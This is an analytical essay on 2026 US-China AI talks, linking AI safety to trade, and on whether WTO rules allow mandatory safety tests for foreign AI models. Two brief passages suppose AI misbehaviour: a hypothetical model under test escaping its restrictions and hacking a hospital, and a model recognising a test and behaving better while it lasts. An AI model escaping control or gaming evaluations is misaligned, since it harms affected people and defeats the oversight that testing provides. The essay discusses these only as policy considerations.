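On 24 September, the day Xi came to the White House, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But Xi publicly called that day for safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Both leaders had rejected calls from the American tech industry to slow AI development (*Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi*, 2026), so Trump may have meant only that neither of them wanted a slowdown.

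Trump and Xi agreed on two new arrangements anyway. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a channel for reporting incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. China's foreign ministry welcomed the American term but called the forum an AI dialogue. The different names could cause trouble if one government thinks the incident channel covers only the most advanced systems and the other expects to hear about any serious AI failure.

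The same fact sheet listed the trade results. The Board of Trade had agreed to recommend lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China planned to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. The United States imported about $439 billion of goods from China in 2024, so the cuts would cover roughly 7% of those imports.

The truce was due to expire on 10 November, and Bessent had said the United States was "not in a rush" to extend it (Miami Herald's *US not in a hurry to extend China trade truce, Bessent says*). The two sides then extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027. According to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), Bessent said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. American officials also thought rare-earth deliveries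 were too low.

The Associated Press called the summit short on major breakthroughs in a report that Fortune published as *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The report quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. That is a fair description of the intention, but the governments hadn't named anyone to staff the working-level channel.

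### Bessent's plan for November

Bessent set out what the American side wanted from the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the prepared text, which the Treasury released. Bessent discussed the two boards, soybeans and coal before turning to "superintelligence". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge of them, and to be able to alert each other promptly to serious incidents involving their models.

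This is the closest the two governments have come to cooperating on AI safety evaluations. The plan is modest, because the two sides can exchange methods without showing each other a model or accepting each other's results. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September agreement didn't list testing, so the plan may have been more American than joint.

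The alert channel had even larger gaps. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that neither government had explained who would staff it, what counted as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American model under test escaped its restrictions and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, for example, the Chinese official who took the American call would need to know what it meant and have some reason to believe it for the call to help.

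### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that settled little. They spent parts of the hour on trade, farm purchases, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz.

After the summit, many reports said the two leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from Trump's NBC interview that day, in which he said it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). No official text from either government appears to contain the phrase. Trump also said he opposed strong AI regulation, and Euronews' *Trump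 rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the leaders' positions. "Minimum guardrails" is therefore best read as Trump's description of a conversation, though it is still a change from September, when he didn't want any guardrails.

The understanding on military AI is more specific. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Warships in both navies carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, so if those guns count as AI, both countries would already be breaking the wider version. The narrower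 version would allow the guns, and possibly also a drone that picks its own targets once a human has launched the operation.

In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Biden had already affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons but rests mainly on a television interview. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

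It isn't clear whether the promised November dialogue took place. On 17 November the governments still hadn't announced a date for it. The Korea Times interpreted the White House's deadline as a reference to the Shenzhen summit, in which case the presidents' conversation about superintelligence may have been the dialogue. If officials held a separate meeting, neither government appears to have published its date, participants or results by 6 December. That is a poor start for a dialogue meant to prevent misunderstandings, although officials might have good reasons to keep the early sessions quiet.

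### Chips before the summit, tariffs after it

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The November Section 301 proposals, which included China, followed six days after the meeting.

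| Date | Trade and chips | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Busan | Truce; US suspends its blacklist rule | Little discussed |
| May 2026, Beijing | Leaders charter the two boards | Talk of guardrails and a best-practice protocol |
| September 2026, Washington | Truce extended to 10 January; tariff cuts recommended | Dialogue and incident channel agreed |
| 10–19 November 2026, Shenzhen | First Board of Trade meeting (13th); chip rule (16th) | Testing plan; understanding on military decisions (19th) |
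| 25 November 2026 | Section 301 proposals | No announcement |
| Mid-December 2026, Miami | Truce and tariff cuts to be decided | No published agenda |

The two governments see the chip rule differently. Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". A China Daily editorial on 12 November, before the new rule, accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China, but still called for more dialogue. China hosted Trump as planned after the rule came out, so the chip dispute didn't stop the leaders from discussing AI.

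China may also have carried on because it was hosting 20 other economies that week and didn't want to spoil its own summit, and because it wanted the truce. In early November, Greer had pressed Vice Premier He Lifeng for "concrete actions" on China's past promises, and China had complained about American restrictions, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*. With the tariff cuts and the future of the truce left to be settled in Miami, neither side had much to gain by walking out.

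### A deal between allies that stopped

By contrast, AI cooperation between the United States and the United Kingdom did stall over trade. On 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, the two countries signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. On AI, it promised joint research programmes and closer work between the two governments' testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two bodies were to develop better ways of measuring models, study what the most advanced ones can do, and exchange staff.

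The memorandum was to take effect only alongside substantial progress on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the tariff agreement the two countries had announced that May. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the United States had paused the tech deal because it was frustrated by Britain's slow progress on trade barriers, such as rules on food and industrial goods. The dispute did not concern how either country tests AI models.

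The pause didn't necessarily stop the institutes from working together. They had signed their own agreement in April 2024, when both were called AI safety institutes, and had jointly tested several models before the tech deal existed. Their shared work in the international network doesn't depend on the deal either. But the pause put the new commitments in doubt, including the staff exchanges. The deal is a non-binding memorandum, so neither government has to give notice when it stops or restarts work. That makes the deal's present status hard to determine and makes it a weak basis for planning something like a two-year exchange.

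### The arguments over linkage

Supporters of issue linkage argue that it makes some agreements possible. Suppose (with invented numbers) that two rival powers consider letting each other's experts test their most powerful models. The leading country values this at 10. The other country expects to lose 3, because the tests might expose its companies' secrets. It wants a tariff cut worth 8 to it, which would cost the leading country 2. Each proposal would fail on its own because one country would lose from it. A deal combining them is worth 8 to the leading country and 5 to the other, so both should sign.

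A truce also gives safety officials access to leaders. AI officials rarely get an hour with a president, but trade negotiations have produced three summits this year, with a fourth to come. A leader who has personally agreed to an alert channel can order a reluctant ministry to use it.

A drawback of linkage is that the AI measure lasts only as long as the trade deal. If the truce has a 30% chance of lapsing within a year, and everything tied to it lapses too, the expected value of the package above is 5.6 for the leader and 3.5 for the other country, which is still much better than nothing.

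Suppose an alert channel is worth 4 to each country and has no downside for either. Both would agree to it without any tariff cut. Tying it to the truce lowers its value from 4 to 2.8 and gains nothing. It also lets each side threaten to close the channel. During a tariff dispute, the country that values the channel less can demand concessions for keeping it open.

Linking AI measures to trade makes sense when one side would otherwise refuse them, but is a mistake when both sides want them anyway. The United States and China both want nearly everything they have discussed. Alerts, exchanges of testing methods and human control over major military operations require little sacrifice from either country. Harder measures, such as limits on training or outside inspection of models, might well require a trade concession, but the record so far includes no such measures.

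An alert channel has some downside for a government that fears embarrassment, and China may see any detailed discussion of its models as against its interests. Formally separate issues can also affect each other. China suspended arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, although no agreement connected the two. In August 2022 it cancelled military talks and suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. Keeping AI out of a trade agreement wouldn't stop either government from punishing the other by refusing to talk.

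### The Soviet precedent

Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger made linkage a deliberate policy towards the Soviet Union. When Nixon took office in January 1969, the Soviet government was ready to start talks on limiting strategic weapons. Nixon delayed the talks, hoping to get Soviet help over Vietnam and the Middle East first. By the time they began that November, he had received very little.

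Offering rewards seems to have gone better than withholding talks. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement (SALT I) and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A large grain deal followed in July, and a trade agreement in October promised the Soviet Union most-favoured-nation treatment. Historians can't say how much the prospect of trade contributed to the arms agreements, since the Soviet Union had strong military reasons to want them.

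Congress then added its own condition with the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which denied most-favoured-nation treatment to communist countries that restricted emigration. The amendment was part of the Trade Act of 1974, which also contains Section 301. The Soviet government rejected the trade agreement in January 1975. Emigration of Soviet Jews, which the amendment's supporters wanted to increase, fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

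The arms agreements outlived the trade agreement. They had their own texts, and a joint commission met at least twice a year to deal with complaints about compliance. Negotiators finished a second agreement, SALT II, in 1979. In January 1980, President Carter responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan by asking the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, and the next day he cut grain sales. The Senate never voted, but both governments said they would respect the limits and mostly did for several years.

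The hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, outlasted all of this. It is the closest Cold War equivalent of the AI incident channel, and neither government had made it conditional on anything else. The comparison is imperfect, since the hotline had one obvious purpose and few potential users, whereas an AI incident could begin inside a private company that hasn't told its own government.

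### How the arguments hold up

The US-China record fits the access argument fairly well. The two governments held only one round of dialogue on AI under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In 2026 the presidents discussed AI at every summit, and the incident channel went from nothing to an agreed, though empty, commitment in about four months.

Trade may not explain these results, however. The Geneva talks took place the day Biden announced a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons came without any trade deal, just after Trump had won an election on a promise of much higher tariffs. AI models have also become far more capable since then, which would have pushed AI up the agenda anyway. Meetings between leaders or senior officials were common to the 2024 and 2026 results, while falling tariffs were not.

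There is even less evidence that either side made a trade concession to get one on AI. Lower tariffs on toys and farm goods were paired with higher purchases of coal, while both countries made the same AI promises. In Shenzhen, the United States offered no relief on chips and still got the military understanding. In Busan, Trump suspended the blacklist rule in exchange for rare earths.

The AI talks survived the chip rule, but the truce has never lapsed, so nobody knows whether the talks would survive if it did. The only clear case of a trade dispute stopping AI cooperation is the British one, where the text made cooperation conditional. No published text does the same to the US-China dialogue, but that is partly because hardly any text exists, and an unwritten arrangement is easy to drop without anyone admitting it.

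The Soviet record suggests that a separate document with a standing body and a schedule of meetings protects safety talks, whatever bargain produced it. The US-China channel could have these by January without either side conceding anything on tariffs or chips. The two governments would have to name the offices that send and receive alerts, define an incident in writing, and schedule the next meeting for after 10 January.

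## Do WTO rules let a country require safety tests for foreign AI?

A government can write its own testing rule without waiting for the United States and China to agree. Suppose a country passes a law that any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations) must pass tests at a domestic laboratory before a company may offer it there. The laboratory asks the model for help with making a virus or breaking into a power company's network, and checks the developer's training records.

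The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the invented law (Sekine 2024, *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*). But the Act demands less of developers, who evaluate these models themselves and don't need a pass from a laboratory first.

### A good, a service or part of a product?

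The easiest case is a hospital scanner with a built-in model that looks for tumours. The scanner is a good, so the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers it, and so does the TBT Agreement if the testing law counts as a technical regulation. Since a 2001 dispute over asbestos, WTO judges have treated a rule as a technical regulation if it applies to identifiable products, lays down their characteristics and is mandatory. A rule that the scanner's model must not give dangerous answers meets all three conditions, and the laboratory test is then a conformity assessment procedure under the same agreement.

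Unlike a physical product, a chatbot on a foreign server probably counts as a service under GATS. Lachmann notes that a WTO panel in a dispute over online gambling relied on technological neutrality, the principle that a commitment on a service covers it however the supplier delivers it. A country that opened its market to foreign data processing in the 1990s therefore can't easily argue that its commitment excludes processing delivered over the internet.

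Each country has its own list of commitments under GATS. The EU and the United States made broad commitments on computer services, China made narrower ones, and some members made none. Members drew up these lists using a 1991 classification that has no entry for AI, so a chatbot that drafts a contract might count as data processing, legal advice or neither. The same testing law could therefore break one country's commitments and face almost no GATS limits in another, although most-favoured-nation treatment applies to nearly all services, listed or not.

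Some products can be either goods or services. Sekine gives the example of AI car navigation, which a driver can buy as a device or download as an app. The EU has generally sided with governments that want GATS to cover such content even when a company could also sell it as a good. Yet it notified the AI Act under the TBT Agreement, which covers only goods. Fang's *欧盟《人工智能法案》在GATS规则下的合法性* examines the Act's bans on certain AI practices under GATS.

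A government couldn't avoid the WTO's rules on goods by labeling its measure a regulation of services, or vice versa. In the 1990s Canada taxed advertising in certain foreign-owned magazines and argued that the tax concerned advertising services, on which it had made no commitments. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1997 that a magazine is a good, and that GATT and GATS can both apply to the same measure. *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* (고, 2026), an article by a South Korean trade official writing in a personal capacity, applies this to AI. The TBT Agreement would cover a product's physical side but not the services attached to it. Other governments might then be notified of only part of a rule and never get to comment on the rest.

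### Does the threshold favour domestic developers?

The hypothetical law could discriminate against foreign developers even though it doesn't mention nationality. Suppose the only models above the threshold are eight American and Chinese ones, and the country's own two developers have trained nothing larger than 7 × 10^25 operations. The foreign developers would then have to wait for laboratory tests, while both domestic developers could sell their models immediately.

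The United States lost a similar case over cigarettes. In 2009 it banned flavours that attract young smokers, including clove, but exempted menthol. Most clove cigarettes smoked in the US came from Indonesia, while American companies made nearly all the menthol ones. In *US–Clove Cigarettes* (2012) the Appellate Body ruled that the ban broke the national treatment rule in Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement. It asked whether the ban made imports less competitive than similar domestic products and, if so, whether that harm came entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The US government said that banning menthol could cause withdrawal symptoms in millions of smokers and create a black market. The Appellate Body wasn't convinced, because menthol, like clove, attracts young people by hiding the harshness of tobacco.

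A chatbot trained with 7 × 10^25 operations and one trained with 1.2 × 10^26 do much the same jobs for the same customers, so a panel would probably treat them as similar products. The country would have to justify regulating them differently. It has a reasonable argument, since models trained with more computing tend to have more abilities, including dangerous ones. But better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers to get much of its ability for a fraction of the computing. If a domestic model below the threshold is as useful for making a dangerous virus as a foreign model above it, the exemption looks a lot like the one for menthol cigarettes.

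*US–Tuna II* suggests how a country could defend a rule that treats suppliers differently. The United States allowed a "dolphin-safe" label only on tuna caught in certain ways. Its conditions were strictest in the part of the Pacific where Mexican boats chased dolphins to find the tuna beneath them, and looser in the waters that supplied most of the tuna for American canneries. The Appellate Body ruled against the United States in 2012 because the looser conditions ignored dolphins killed by other fishing methods. The US government revised its rules twice, and the Appellate Body accepted them in December 2018, ten years after Mexico's complaint. The conditions still differed between fisheries, but they now matched the risk to dolphins in each one.

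A country with a threshold for AI would therefore need evidence that danger rises around that number. Nobody has good evidence that 10^26 is the right number rather than 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26. A regulator could easily show good faith by testing a few models on both sides of the threshold every year and moving it when the results no longer fit.

A country has less freedom to require safety tests if the AI model counts as a service. In a 2016 dispute over Argentina's financial rules, the Appellate Body declined to consider legitimate regulatory distinctions when deciding whether a rule discriminates under GATS, the WTO's services agreement. A rule that puts foreign suppliers of similar services at a disadvantage therefore breaks the duty not to discriminate, and the government has to rely on the agreement's list of exceptions to justify it.

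### Is the test stricter than necessary?

A rule that treats everyone equally can still be illegal if it restricts trade too much. Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement sets this limit for the safety requirement itself, the rule that a model must not help people make viruses. Countries may set requirements that serve a legitimate objective, such as human health or safety, but these must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve it, taking into account the risks of not achieving it.

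The complaining government has to show that a less restrictive measure would work as well, and governments have usually failed to do so. The Appellate Body reversed panel findings that the tuna label and American labels for the origin of meat breached Article 2.2. Indonesia also lost this argument over clove cigarettes. Several tobacco-growing countries failed to overturn Australia's law on plain cigarette packets, although they proposed higher taxes and a higher minimum age for buyers instead. The final ruling, in 2020, was that these measures could work alongside plain packets but not replace them.

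The severity of a possible AI accident would help the country defend its safety tests. The EU's defeat over hormone-treated beef is a less worrying precedent than it looks, because that case fell under the WTO's separate agreement on food safety, which requires governments to base their rules on a risk assessment. Article 2.2 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade only lists scientific information among the things to consider.

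The laboratory test has to meet a different standard, in Article 5.1.2. It may not be stricter than necessary to give the importing country adequate confidence that a product follows its rules. According to 고, WTO judges accept that no system of checks can remove all risk, and they allow stricter checks where a product that breaks the rules could do more harm. An outside inspection can be justified for a high-voltage component but not for an ordinary toy. If a developer's own signed declaration gave the same confidence as a laboratory test, the test would be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

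A complaining government would focus on the words "domestic laboratory". Under the agreement, the location of testing facilities must not cause applicants unnecessary inconvenience. Requiring domestic testing is less of a problem for a model than for a tractor, because a laboratory can test a model over the internet while it stays on the developer's servers. The requirement becomes a serious problem if the law makes developers hand over a copy, since anyone who steals the copy can run the model.

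Developers in comparable situations must also have equal access to testing. Ukraine raised this issue in a complaint about railway equipment after Russian certifiers refused to inspect Ukrainian factories, saying that travel there was unsafe. As 고 explains, the Appellate Body decided that whether situations are comparable depends mainly on whether the regulator can check the product. A laboratory might therefore treat a foreign developer differently if it couldn't verify the developer's records, but not just because the developer was foreign.

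Updates could make a reasonable testing requirement unreasonable. Suppose a full test takes six weeks and a developer releases a new version every eight weeks. Users in the country would have the newest version for only two weeks in every eight. Azevedo points out that after a product changes, the agreement limits a new assessment to what the regulator needs for adequate confidence. A full retest after a change to a chatbot's tone of voice would be hard to defend.

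GATS has a weaker version of these rules. In sectors where a country has made commitments, its technical standards should not be more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. Sekine thinks that requirements such as human oversight of high-risk AI would count as technical standards, and a test for dangerous answers probably would too. But "quality" poorly describes the aim of such a test, which is to protect people who aren't customers. A customer who wants help making a virus would get better service from the dangerous model. A panel would therefore have to read "quality" broadly to accept the test, or the country would need an exception.

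### Do ISO standards count?

Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement requires countries to follow relevant international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for their aim. This duty made China's WAPI rule hard to defend. The EU lost *EC–Sardines* (2002) because it had reserved the name "sardines" for a European species, although an international food standard let Peru sell its own fish under names such as "Peruvian sardines".

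The obvious source of international AI standards is the joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In August 2024, Azevedo counted 31 standards the committee had published and 36 in development. ISO and IEC almost certainly qualify as international standards bodies, because any WTO member's national body can join. But participation is uneven, with few members from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia.

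Their standards are less clearly *relevant* to this test. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, for example by assigning responsibility and keeping records. A company could comply fully and still release a model that explains how to make a virus, so the country could argue that this standard is ineffective for its aim. The country would have more trouble ignoring ISO and IEC's general standard for the competence of testing laboratories, because Article 5.4 contains a similar duty for testing procedures.

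Guidance from the international network of AI safety institutes covers the subject much better, but it probably wouldn't count as an international standard. In the tuna dispute, the United States departed from a definition of "dolphin-safe" that came from an international agreement on dolphin conservation. The Appellate Body held that the definition wasn't an international standard, because new countries could join the agreement only if existing members invited them. The network began as a group of ten without China, so a country that follows its guidance probably gets no legal protection.

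Under Article 2.5, a rule that serves an aim such as health or safety and is in accordance with a relevant international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The panel in the Australian packaging case required the rule to match the standard closely, and held that guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty were not such a standard. Governments could therefore make AI tests legally safer by turning the network's methods into an ISO/IEC standard, though China and others would then have a say in the text.

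고 doubts that countries will agree easily. Traditional standards set physical quantities such as voltage, while many worries about AI concern values such as privacy and fairness, on which countries differ. This is a good reason to expect disagreement over bias in hiring software, but it applies less to viruses, since no government wants chatbots to help the public make them.

### Rules about how a model was made

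The invented law applies to models based on how much computing went into their training, and the laboratory also looks at training records. Trade lawyers have argued for decades about rules like this, which concern how a product was made as well as what it is. The TBT Agreement covers rules on product characteristics and on "related" production methods. In a 2014 case about the EU's ban on seal products, the Appellate Body said that a production method must have a sufficient connection to the product's characteristics to count as related. The ban's exceptions depended largely on who had hunted the seal and why. The Appellate Body held that such conditions weren't product characteristics and overturned the panel's finding that the ban was a technical regulation, but it did not decide whether the ban set out related production methods.

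Training is much more closely connected to the product than a seal hunter's identity is. Most of what a model can do comes from its training, and training records can show things a test misses, such as whether the developer removed virus research from the data. A rule about the wages of people who labelled the data would lack this connection, because nobody could detect those wages in the model's behaviour. In 2024 a panel took a fairly broad view of product characteristics. It treated EU rules on which palm-oil fuels could count as renewable energy as technical regulations, although palm oil from recently cleared land burns the same way as other palm oil.

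If a panel decided that the training rules fell outside the TBT Agreement, the rules could still be legal, but the country would have to defend them under GATT's general exceptions. The United States used those exceptions to defend a ban on shrimp from countries whose boats drowned sea turtles. It lost in 1998, partly because it had insisted that other countries adopt essentially the same programme as its own, but won in 2001 after agreeing to accept other programmes that protected turtles equally well. An AI law that required one particular method of filtering training data would have the same weakness as the original shrimp ban.

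### Public morals and public order

The main precedent for defending a rule on internet services is *US–Gambling*. Antigua and Barbuda, which had licensed online casinos that took bets from Americans, complained that US federal laws against remote betting broke a GATS commitment. The United States said it had never meant to open its gambling market, but in 2005 the Appellate Body found that the US commitment on "other recreational services" included gambling. Governments that listed computer services in the 1990s should expect their commitments to be read as covering AI, even if they didn't intend that.

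The judges then found that a complete ban on remote supply amounted to a quota of zero, which a country may not impose in a sector it has opened without limits. Sekine thinks the AI Act could break the same rule by keeping certain services off the market. This argument is weaker against a safety test, because the law lets in every model that passes, however many there are. The argument would be stronger if the laboratory could test only three models a year.

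The United States argued that its laws protected public morals and public order. The Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to combat fraud, money laundering and gambling by children. But the defence failed because another federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States hadn't shown that its ban applied equally to foreign and American companies.

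A country defending an AI test could also use the exception for human life and health, which fits a virus test better than public morals does. The public order exception requires a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and help with an attack on the power grid should qualify. Both exceptions require the measure to be "necessary". According to Sekine, WTO judges decide this by weighing the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade. They then ask whether the government could reasonably have used a less restrictive measure. The country would face the horse-racing problem again if it exempted a model from its own state-funded laboratory or failed to test domestic developers. The separate exception for essential security raises harder issues, which matter more for checks on an AI agreement.

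### How the EU's AI Act fares

Scholars disagree about how easily the AI Act could satisfy these rules. Sekine concludes that it can be judged consistent with WTO law, mainly through the GATS exceptions, but considers the necessity requirement the hardest to meet. Because the EU can order a system off the market, it would have to show that its rules contribute substantially to protecting safety and rights and that no less restrictive measure would be enough. Soprana's *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) looks at how the Act's bans, such as the one on using AI for social scoring, may conflict with trade rules.

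고 is more worried and concentrates on conformity assessment. 고 finds the TBT Agreement flexible enough to accommodate the Act but still sees considerable conflicts, because the agreement's drafters assumed that a product stays the same after testing. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. If the EU applies this requirement loosely, the original certificate no longer gives adequate confidence in the system. If it demands a new assessment after minor updates, it breaks Article 5.1.2 of the agreement. The Act exempts changes that the developer planned and had assessed in advance, but 고 points out that developers can't foresee everything a system will learn.

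The objection is sound in principle, but it concerns how the EU will apply the Act, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. Most systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, don't need an outside test. The developer checks its own quality system and technical documents, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the label that EU law requires on many products. The only systems on the list that can need an outside test are biometric ones, such as facial recognition, and only when the developer hasn't fully applied the official standards. The invented law, which requires a laboratory test for every large model, would be much easier to challenge.

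고 also criticises the Act's rules on data and secrecy. Training data for high-risk systems must be free of errors "as far as possible", which 고 says may be unrealistic for the huge, messy datasets that developers use. That qualifier makes the criticism much weaker. Outside bodies can also gain access to a trained model and its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. 고 thinks this may conflict with the duty to protect commercial secrets, but that duty mainly concerns what inspectors do with secrets after receiving them. The better argument is that the EU may ask only for information it needs, and parameters alone rarely explain why a model gave an answer.

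### What governments have said in Geneva

According to 고, China argued in the TBT Committee in March and July 2022 that requiring data to be "free of errors and complete" was unrealistic for machine learning, and asked the EU to delete the requirement or define it better. China's other objections, to the definition of AI and to access to source code, also had little visible effect.

Governments facing complaints about digital products have sometimes replied that the TBT Agreement doesn't apply. Lachmann found that South Korea once said a standard for mobile internet software belonged under GATS, the WTO's services agreement, and that China said the TBT Committee had no business discussing cross-border data transfers. India argued that its telecoms rules were outside the TBT Agreement because they protected national security, and the United States replied that the agreement lists national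 security among the legitimate aims of a technical regulation. Governments now rarely argue that the agreement doesn't apply, and the EU didn't do so when China asked about the AI Act. It answered the questions on their merits, so members are starting to treat the committee as a proper place to discuss AI even though they haven't settled whether AI is a good.

The WTO's Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) committee discussed 70 trade concerns in March 2026, 18 of them new, according to a WTO news item in Business and Maritime West Africa, *WTO TBT Members Mark Two Years of Verification Guidelines, Discuss Trade Concerns* (2026). The new concerns included cybersecurity rules, but the item doesn't mention any about AI. The committee held a session on critical and emerging technologies, including AI, in 2025.

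By late 2025, none of the 47 digital concerns that Lachmann studied had become a formal dispute. One explanation is that a government may not want to win, because a ruling against another country's measure could also stop it from adopting a similar one. China, for example, requires security assessments for some public chatbots, so a ruling that governments can't require AI testing before release would be awkward for it.

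### The case against the test, and the reply

A good lawyer for the exporting country would probably challenge the requirement to test in the importing country's laboratory rather than dispute the danger of AI. If the developer's home government has already tested the model for the same abilities, with more experienced staff, a second test takes six weeks and exposes the developer's secrets again. The importing country could read the existing report and ask for more tests where it has doubts, which would give it the same confidence while restricting trade much less. The lawyer would add that the test achieves little. A criminal can use a model just below the threshold or download one from abroad, and a model that recognises a test may behave better while it lasts. On this argument, the law delays eight foreign models but not two domestic ones, and the virus remains about as likely as before.

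The importing country would reply that it may choose its own level of protection. In the asbestos dispute, Canada proposed that France allow asbestos under controlled conditions instead of banning it. The Appellate Body upheld the ban because France had chosen to stop the health risk and controlled use would leave some of it. A test that catches one dangerous model in ten may be worth having if the harm is large enough. Plain packaging rules for cigarettes were also upheld, even though they didn't stop most smokers from smoking. The country can also argue that foreign test reports don't yet give it the same confidence as its own tests. Joint exercises by national AI institutes showed that settings such as randomness can change a model's score, and a government whose companies lead the industry has a commercial interest in a favorable report.

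This reply is a good defense of testing in general but a weaker one of the law's details. The country's right to choose its level of protection doesn't justify exempting a domestic model with the same abilities, or having its own laboratory ignore a foreign report that covers everything on its list. A panel would probably accept a mandatory safety test but reject the threshold, the requirement to use a domestic laboratory, or both.

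Losing a WTO case would not repeal the law, because WTO judges can recommend that a country change its law to comply but can't strike it down. After losing to Indonesia, the United States kept its ban on clove cigarettes and settled the dispute in 2014. It also kept its gambling laws after losing to Antigua, and arbitrators allowed Antigua to withhold $21 million a year in trade benefits, including protection for American copyrights. That sum would not deter a government that believed its test prevented a disaster.

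### Designing a test that survives

| Choice | Easier to attack | Easier to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Only those above 10^26 operations | Also smaller models with the same dangerous abilities |
| Pass mark | Laboratory decides case by case | Published abilities and limits, with secret questions |
| Place | Developer hands over a copy | Remote testing, and credible foreign results count |
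| Updates | Full retest of every version | Short retest when abilities may have changed |
| Training | One required method | Any method that removes the danger |
| Timing | Immediate effect | Notice to the WTO and at least six months to prepare |

The legal risks from these choices accumulate because a complaining government needs to win only one of its claims. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the law has a 50% chance of losing on discrimination, 60% on the domestic laboratory and 30% on retesting. If the three results are independent, the law has only a 14% chance of surviving all three claims. Accepting credible foreign results might cut the laboratory risk to 20%, which would double the chance of survival to 28%. If the country also covers smaller dangerous models and shortens its retests, cutting the discrimination risk to 15% and the retesting risk to 10%, the chance of survival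 rises to 61%. In practice the results wouldn't be independent, since a panel that distrusts the law on one point may distrust it on the others.

Some of the legally safer choices make the test less effective. 고 notes that governments must publish their procedures in advance, although the details of an AI test may be hard to settle early. Publishing too much would let developers train a model to pass the test. The country can probably publish the abilities it tests for and keep the questions secret, as schools do with exams, but no WTO panel has ruled on this.

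Notice periods cause a similar problem. WTO members have agreed that exporters should normally get at least six months between the publication of a technical regulation and the date it takes effect, and the United States broke that rule when it gave cigarette makers only three. Some AI models are out of date in less than six months. The agreement lets a government act faster when urgent safety problems arise, so a country could deal with one alarming model before its general rule took effect, but it would have to tell the other members immediately what the problem was.

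## Do trade agreements stop governments from inspecting AI models?

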